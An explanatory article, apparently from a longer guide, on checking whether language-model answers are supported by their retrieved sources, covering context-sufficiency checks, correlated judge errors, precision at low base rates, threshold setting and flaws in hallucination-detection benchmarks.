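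Wikipedia has since restricted generated text more broadly. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) reports that a new guideline bans such text from new and existing articles. Editors may still use a model to suggest improvements to their own writing, provided they review the changes and the model adds no content. If editors establish that a user has a history of AI use, *Presumptive removal of AI-generated content* allows them to undo a series of that user's changes without reviewing each one. Checking every claim would take too long, so these rules treat a text's origin as a reason to remove it, which inevitably removes some accurate text.

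For a single false reference, *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* advises removing both the citation and the content it was meant to support. The content might be true, but an editor who wants to keep it can look for a real source.

Fake sources are only a small part of the problem. *Generative AI and Wikipedia editing* describes a review of articles that a detector had flagged as AI-written. Only 7% had fake sources, but more than two-thirds contained claims that did not appear in the real sources they cited.

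## Combining the signals and setting a threshold

Most of the signals described so far compare an answer with its context or measure how the model used that context. They don't help if the context lacks the answer or contains a wrong one, so a system should check the context first, which it can do before the model writes anything.

### Whether the context can answer the question

Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer to the question. The two footbridge passages are sufficient for "When did the bridge open?" but not for "Who designed it?", although both name the bridge. Inconclusive or contradictory text is also insufficient. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, since there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille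 makes the context sufficient.

A checker can apply this definition without knowing the right answer. Given one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels in 93% of 115 cases. Parchiev and colleagues tested various checkers on SQuAD 2.0, where some questions have no answer in the accompanying passage.

| Checker | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned judge | 0.957 |
| Qwen3-4B, prompted | 0.924 |
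| DeBERTa-v3-large, fine-tuned encoder | 0.913 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, prompted | 0.913 |
| Best probe | 0.879 |
| Best single measure of the model's uncertainty | 0.588 |
| ModernBERT-large, fine-tuned encoder | 0.500 |

The prompted Qwen3-4B scored only 0.636 at judging whether its own answers to SQuAD questions were supported, so checking the context was the easier task. DeBERTa had already learned entailment from other data, which probably explains its lead over ModernBERT.

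SQuAD's unanswerable questions are a meaningful test because people wrote them to look answerable. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, counted how many of a question's words appear in the passage. This count scored 0.993 at separating answerable questions from unrelated ones, but only 0.573 at separating them from SQuAD's unanswerable ones. A team that tests a checker on unrelated questions will therefore greatly overrate it.

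RINSE checks whether retrieved passages are sufficient to answer a question by adding up three scores: whether the passages cover every part of the question, whether any passage offers an answer, and whether a small language model classifies them as sufficient when it processes them together. Across six datasets, it ranked sufficient passages above insufficient ones 83.7% of the time, compared with 78.4% for a frontier model. RINSE takes 36.5 milliseconds per question.

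Telling the main model to decline is much less reliable. Chen, Hua and Xiao instructed 12 open models with up to 32 billion parameters to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The models still answered between 40.0% and 99.3% of the unanswerable questions, and they refused up to 29.7% of the answerable ones.

A model may answer correctly even when its context is insufficient. The large models that Joren and colleagues tested were right on 35% to 62% of such questions, because they knew the answer from training, guessed between two options or filled a gap in the passages. A system that must stay within its sources should still decline these questions, but a system that only has to be right would lose many correct answers by doing so. For the second kind of system, Joren and colleagues combined the sufficiency label with the model's stated confidence to predict errors. At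 some settings this improved accuracy on the answered questions by more than 10% over confidence alone, but for one model and dataset the label did not improve on confidence alone.

A single yes-or-no label is also too coarse for questions with several parts. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) tests models on questions that the context only partly covers, so they have to answer some parts and decline others. If a system is asked when the footbridge opened and who designed it, and the context gives only the date, it should give the date and say that it has no source for the designer.

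### Errors in the context itself

Joren and colleagues deliberately count a context as sufficient even if the answer in it is wrong. The misprinted passage A is therefore sufficient for the opening date. A tag on the date would be valid, a quotation would match word for word, a judge would find support, and ablation would confirm that the model relied on the passage. These results would all be correct, but the date would still be nine days off. An outdated price list or medical guideline causes the same problem.

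Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, tested how such errors affect models' answers. Setiawan took a passage that answered a question, replaced the answer with a plausible wrong one, and mixed the passage with four others that contained no answer. Three models with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters were instructed to decline if the context was insufficient. They answered at most 3% of questions when the passages lacked the answer, but 41.6% when one passage contained the planted error. Of those answers, 63% repeated the error and 3% were right. Larger models may have learned more of the true answers, but a fluent edited passage gives any reader little sign that it is wrong.

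The error can only be seen by comparing the answer with something outside the context. Setiawan had the models answer again without passages, and had the system decline if a confident answer from memory conflicted with the first one. This cut the share of misleading questions answered to 13.3%, but it also discarded many correct answers. A version that used an entailment model kept more of the correct answers but failed when memory and the passage contained the same wrong answer.

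A second document is a better reference if its author did not copy the first. Five web pages that repeat one misprinted press release count as one source. For facts that change, a document's date matters more than how many others match it.

### The signals side by side

| Signal | What a pass or a match establishes | Access | Cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency check | The context contains a plausible answer | Question and context | One small model call | Passes a wrong or outdated source |
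| Source tag | The model had the tagged text and named it | Control of the prompt | Almost none | Valid tag beside an unsupported claim |
| Exact quotation | The quoted words are in the source | Control of the prompt | A text search and a longer answer | Genuine quotation that covers only part of the claim |
| Comparison with the context | The context states or implies the claim | Answer and context | One or more model calls | Passes familiar additions, flags valid inferences |
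| Ablation | Removing the text changes the output | Token probabilities from reruns | Often dozens of runs | Repeated or already known facts look unused |
| Attention measures and probes | The answer resembles sound answers in the training data | Internals of the model or a substitute | Little computing, many labelled examples | Low accuracy on new tasks |
| Stated confidence | The model professes to be sure | Control of the prompt | A few tokens, often extra training | Confident errors |
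| Reference lookup | The cited work exists | Finished text | Index searches and a person's time | Failed searches, real titles with invented authors |
| Watermark | A particular system chose many of the words | Secret key | Little computing | Too weak in short or factual text |
| Leftover codes | Someone copied text or a link from a chatbot | Finished text | A text search | Easy to delete |

For a system that answers from retrieved passages, a reasonable order of use is:

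1. Check whether the passages can answer the question, and search again if they can't.
2. Have the model add tags and short quotations, and let software verify them.
3. Compare every claim with the whole context, including claims that passed the second step.
4. Look up any references, and compare claims that could do harm with a second source.
5. Run ablation or planting tests on a sample, to find out whether the system really uses its sources.

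Watermarks and leftover codes are not in the list because they concern who wrote the text.

The main argument for this order is cost, because the early steps are cheap and catch problems that would waste the later ones. Even the third step doesn't need an expensive model for every claim. *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (2026) tested five judges that cost 0.5% to 10% as much as GPT-6 Sol. They matched or came close to a large generative judge at detecting factual errors and conflicts with the context, but were worse at detecting faulty logic and failures to follow instructions. A system could send only those harder cases to the large model. Parchiev and colleagues tested the first and third steps together, as described below. The rest of the order combines results from separate experiments.

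### How many flags are right

Suppose a system produces 1,000 claims, 50 of them fabricated. A detector with a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 5% flags 40 of the fabricated claims and, on average, 47.5 of the 950 sound ones. Its precision is 40 / 87.5, or 46%, so more than half of its flags are false alarms. With b as the base rate, the general formula is:

precision = recall × b / (recall × b + false positive rate × (1 − b))

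The same detector has a precision of 80% if a fifth of the claims are fabricated, and 14% if only one in 100 is.

When few references are fabricated, most of the flags raised by reference-checking software can be false alarms. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for such tools, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right if 2% of references were fabricated. By the formula above, GPT-5.1 was only about twice as likely to flag a fabricated reference as a sound one. Even the best tool raised four or five false alarms for each fabrication it caught at base rates of 1% to 2%. At the 0.144% base rate that İlter found in survey papers, a checker with 95% recall and a 1% false positive rate would have a precision of 12%.

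A follow-up check can raise precision. Suppose it has a recall of 70% and a false positive rate of 10%, and runs only on the 87.5 claims the detector flagged. If its errors are independent of the detector's, 28 fabricated claims and 4.75 sound ones remain flagged. Precision rises to 85%, but recall falls to 56%. If the follow-up check also flags half of the detector's false alarms, 23.75 sound claims remain and precision is only 54%.

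| Rule | Fabricated claims flagged | Sound claims flagged | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector alone | 40 | 47.5 | 46% | 80% |
| Both must flag, independent errors | 28 | 4.75 | 85% | 56% |
| Both must flag, half of the false alarms shared | 28 | 23.75 | 54% | 56% |
| Either may flag, independent errors | 47 | 137.75 | 25% | 94% |

The last row is for a system that runs both checks on every claim. It suits a team that would rather read 185 claims than miss more than three fabrications.

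### Checks that fail together

Two language models are rarely independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. This is close to the task of a support checker. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people and estimated the number of independent votes the panel was worth:

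effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here, k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the result is 2.18 votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise this above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the items, and the best single judge on 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time. Kohli's sample deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings. But *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) reports a similar result for hallucination detection, where none of three combinations of models beat the best single model on any measure.

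Choosing more accurate judges doesn't stop them from making the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models, and between models with the same developer or architecture. Agreement doesn't reveal these shared mistakes, because when models consistently make the same error, a checker has no contradiction to detect (*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, 2026).

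Other signals can fail together too. Every signal of support and use misses errors in the context itself, and the judge misses falsehoods that it and the model both learned in training. Facts the model already knew can distort both ablation and attention measures. Matching names can cause errors in both the model's choice of citation and the output of software that compares words. Probes trained on the same dataset may rely on the same accidental features.

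Checks that work in different ways are more likely to be independent. Searching a text for a quotation does not depend on a judge's background knowledge, and looking up a paper's title in a library index does not depend on a model's recall of it. A team can test for independence on labelled claims by taking the sound claims that the detector wrongly flagged and measuring the share that the follow-up check also flags. In the example above, a share near 10% would indicate independence, and one near 50% would leave precision at 54%.

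### An experiment with two checks

Parchiev and colleagues added two checks to SimpleMem, a system that stores facts from long conversations and retrieves them to answer later questions. The first tested whether the retrieved facts could answer the question, and the second tested whether they supported the finished answer. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B wrote all the answers, and GPT-5.4-mini ran both checks. The last two rows are calculated for comparison.

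| | Accuracy of the answers given | Answers given without support | Questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 62.4% | 20.2% | 0% |
| Check of the context | 72.5% | 17.6% | 21.2% |
| Check of the answer | 68.8% | 12.1% | 20.0% |
| Both checks | 79.3% | 9.8% | 35.9% |
| Declining at random | 62.4% | 20.2% | 35.9% |
| Perfect selection by correctness | 97.3% | not known | 35.9% |

Declining at random removes right and wrong answers in equal proportion, so accuracy stays at 62.4%. A perfect selector that kept the same share of questions (64.1%) would keep every right answer and raise accuracy to 97.3% (62.4 / 64.1). The two checks achieved about half of this possible improvement.

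Per 100 questions, the system gives 62.4 right answers and 37.6 wrong ones without checks. With both checks, it gives 50.8 right and 13.3 wrong, so it withholds 24.3 wrong answers but also 11.6 right ones.

The two checks mostly declined different questions. Only 5.3% of questions were declined by both, compared with the 4.2% expected if their decisions were independent. With probes on the main model's activations instead of GPT-5.4-mini, the overlap was 8.2% and accuracy reached 76.8%.

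These results are probably inflated, because Parchiev and colleagues chose the cut-off scores on the same questions they used for the evaluation and measured missing support with the labels they had used to train the probes. They repeated the test on two other memory systems, with a separate model, Claude Sonnet 5, judging support. With both GPT-5.4-mini checks, Mem0 declined 38.0% of questions, its accuracy rose from 37.8% to 51.0%, and its share of unsupported answers fell from 35.1% to 28.7%. LightMem declined 36.4% of questions, its accuracy rose from 50.2% to 64.5%, and its share of unsupported answers fell from 33.1% to 22.1%. The accuracy gains were again roughly half of what a perfect selector could achieve.

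On Mem0, checking only the context raised accuracy but also increased the share of unsupported answers from 35.1% to 40.9%. The probe that checked answers had its best AUROC on Mem0 (0.876), yet it raised accuracy there by only two points. It had learned to detect unsupported answers, which overlapped only loosely with wrong answers. A detector's AUROC therefore doesn't show how much it will improve a system.

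Declining to answer before the model starts writing also saves computation. On SimpleMem, the main model wrote 86.2% fewer tokens with GPT-5.4-mini as the checker and 5.6% fewer with the probe. On the other two systems, the saving was between 17% and 26%. These figures don't include the computation used by the checks.

### Choosing a threshold

A threshold from a paper reflects that paper's documents and base rate. A team can set its own as follows:

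1. Take a random sample of real answers, and have people label each claim against its context. Two people should label part of the sample to measure how often they agree.
2. Run the detector and record its scores.
3. List the candidate thresholds before looking at the labels.
4. For each threshold, calculate recall, the false positive rate and precision, and choose the one that best fits the cost of each kind of error.
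5. Test the chosen threshold on labelled answers that played no part in the choice.

If a person will check the flagged claims, the threshold should depend on how long checking takes compared with correcting a missed fabrication. If checking a claim takes two minutes and correcting a missed fabrication takes 20, checking saves time on average when the chance of fabrication is above 2/20, or 10%. In the example with 1,000 claims, that chance is 5% overall, 46% for flagged claims and about 1% for the rest. Checking only the flagged claims is therefore worthwhile, even though most flags are wrong.

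Small samples make these figures uncertain. If 1,000 labelled claims contain 50 fabrications and the detector finds 40, the 95% confidence interval for its recall is about 67% to 89%. False alarms also add up over a long answer. With a false positive rate of 5% per claim and independent errors, an answer with 20 sound claims has a 64% chance of at least one flag. A rule that rejects any flagged answer therefore needs a much stricter threshold.

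A team that must keep errors below a limit can allow for this uncertainty. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses a method for image classification that works equally well for text. If a threshold accepts m labelled claims and k of them are fabricated, the upper confidence bound on the true error rate is a quantile of a beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and m − k. For 4 fabrications among 200 accepted claims, the observed rate is 2%, but the 95% bound is 4.5%. If no accepted claims are fabricated, the team needs at least 59 accepted claims to conclude with the same confidence that the rate is below 5%. Trying many thresholds increases the chance that one looks good by luck, so each needs a stricter confidence level.

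*CARE* (2026), a system for medical summaries, controls the average error instead. Each of n labelled documents receives a loss L between 0 and 1, such as the share of its fabricated sentences that the detector misses. The loss must never rise as the setting λ becomes stricter. The system picks the least strict setting for which

(L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new document is then at most α. For example, with 199 documents and a limit of 5%, the losses can total at most 9. The extra 1 in the formula allows for the worst possible result on the new document.

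Both methods assume that new documents resemble the labelled ones, and their guarantees don't apply to individual answers. Limiting one kind of error also doesn't limit the other. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), researchers set a detector to catch 95% of hallucinations by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The detector came close to that target on every dataset, but its false positive rate was 0% on Natural Questions and 87.7% on RAGTruth.

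### Flagging, retrying or declining

Flagging doubtful claims works well in a system whose readers can check them. It keeps the rest of the answer, and a false alarm wastes only a little of the reader's time. But if half the flags are wrong, automatically deleting the flagged claims would remove a lot of sound text.

Retrying makes sense when something can change between attempts. For example, the system can search again if the passages lack the answer, or the model can copy a quotation again if it does not match. Repeating the same request until an answer passes is risky, because each attempt is another chance for a fabrication to get past the checker. Suppose nine in ten answers give an invented name for the footbridge's designer, and the tenth correctly states that the passages do not name one. A checker that catches 80% of the invented names and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct answers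 will let an invented name through 18% of the time if the system gets one attempt, and 41% of the time if it gets up to three.

Asking a judge about the same answer several times does not replace a new source of evidence. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Reducing Contextual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) proves that a majority vote makes errors less likely if the votes are independent and each is better than chance. Repeated votes from one model are unlikely to be independent, because the model tends to misread the same passage in the same way.

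Declining is the best choice when nobody will check the answer and an error would do serious harm. In the SimpleMem figures, the checks withheld 11.6 right answers and 24.3 wrong ones per 100 questions, so as a rough guide they are worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than 48% as much harm as a right answer does good (11.6 / 24.3). This would be true of almost any medical question, but perhaps not of a request for film suggestions. When two sources conflict, the system can also give both answers with their dates and let the reader decide.

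### Judging a published detector

The detector in the worked example would have a precision of 94% on a test set that is half fabricated, so readers should recalculate a published precision using the base rate in their own documents.

*SHAM-Bench* (Huang and Lane, 2026) combines human-labelled datasets in which 3% to 47% of the words are fabricated. The table gives span F1 for three trained detectors and one prompted model.

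| Task | Llama-2-13B trained on RAGTruth | LettuceDetect-large | Encoder trained on PsiloQA | GPT-5-mini, prompted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with context | 0.865 | 0.833 | 0.072 | 0.603 |
| Descriptions from data | 0.654 | 0.614 | 0.089 | 0.528 |
| Summaries | 0.469 | 0.541 | 0.359 | 0.495 |
| Questions without context | 0.367 | 0.324 | 0.338 | 0.402 |
| Biographies | 0.354 | 0.198 | 0.363 | 0.525 |
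| Translations | 0.398 | 0.382 | 0.216 | 0.435 |

The first two detectors were trained on RAGTruth, which supplies all the items in the first two rows, and they did much worse on other tasks. The PsiloQA encoder was trained on text with many fabrications, and it flagged far too much where they were rare. The prompted model never matched the best specialist on the kind of data that specialist was trained on, but its scores varied least. The scores in the first two rows are well above those other papers report on RAGTruth, probably because of a different way of averaging, so only comparisons within the table are reliable.

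A rule that ignores an answer's content can reveal whether a benchmark tests anything useful. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, flagged every RAGTruth description written from data and no other answers. For answers by Llama-2-7B, this rule had an AUROC of 0.712, almost as high as ReDeEP's 0.733, because 86% of the descriptions contained a fabrication. Within single tasks, ReDeEP scored between 0.395 and 0.636. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that rules based only on answer length also rivalled complex detectors.

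Dubanowska and colleagues also trained detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on SQuAD, where their overall AUROC was between 0.48 and 0.55. A detector that Xiong and colleagues trained on RAGTruth transferred better, beating the same model's own step-by-step judgments on two other collections. It transferred less well when they trained it on less varied data.

Poor labels can make a detector look much better than it is. Many studies label an answer as wrong if it shares few words with a short reference answer. When *The Illusion of Progress* replaced such labels with a language model's judgments, which agreed better with people's, the AUROC of one detector fell from 0.852 to 0.584. This is a drop of 31% from the original score. The paper reports 45.9% because it divides the difference by the lower score.

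Labels from a language model have their own bias when the detector is also a language model. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) tested a language model prompted with three examples to act as a judge. Its F1 was 0.929 against labels from a model but 0.692 against human labels for the same answers. Detection scores also varied with the type of error and the length of the context. A fine-tuned detector scored 0.996 on errors that a model had been asked to produce, but 0.663 to 0.671 on two sets of natural errors. Its F1 was 0.725 on contexts under 1,000 characters and 0.504 on those longer than 5,000.

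Tests of whether a system declines to answer unanswerable questions need particularly careful labels, because whether a question is answerable depends on what the search finds. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026) describes how a better search system can find the answer to a question that the dataset marks as unanswerable, so the test penalizes a correct answer. In one dataset, failed searches accounted for 50% to 74% of the questions labelled unanswerable.
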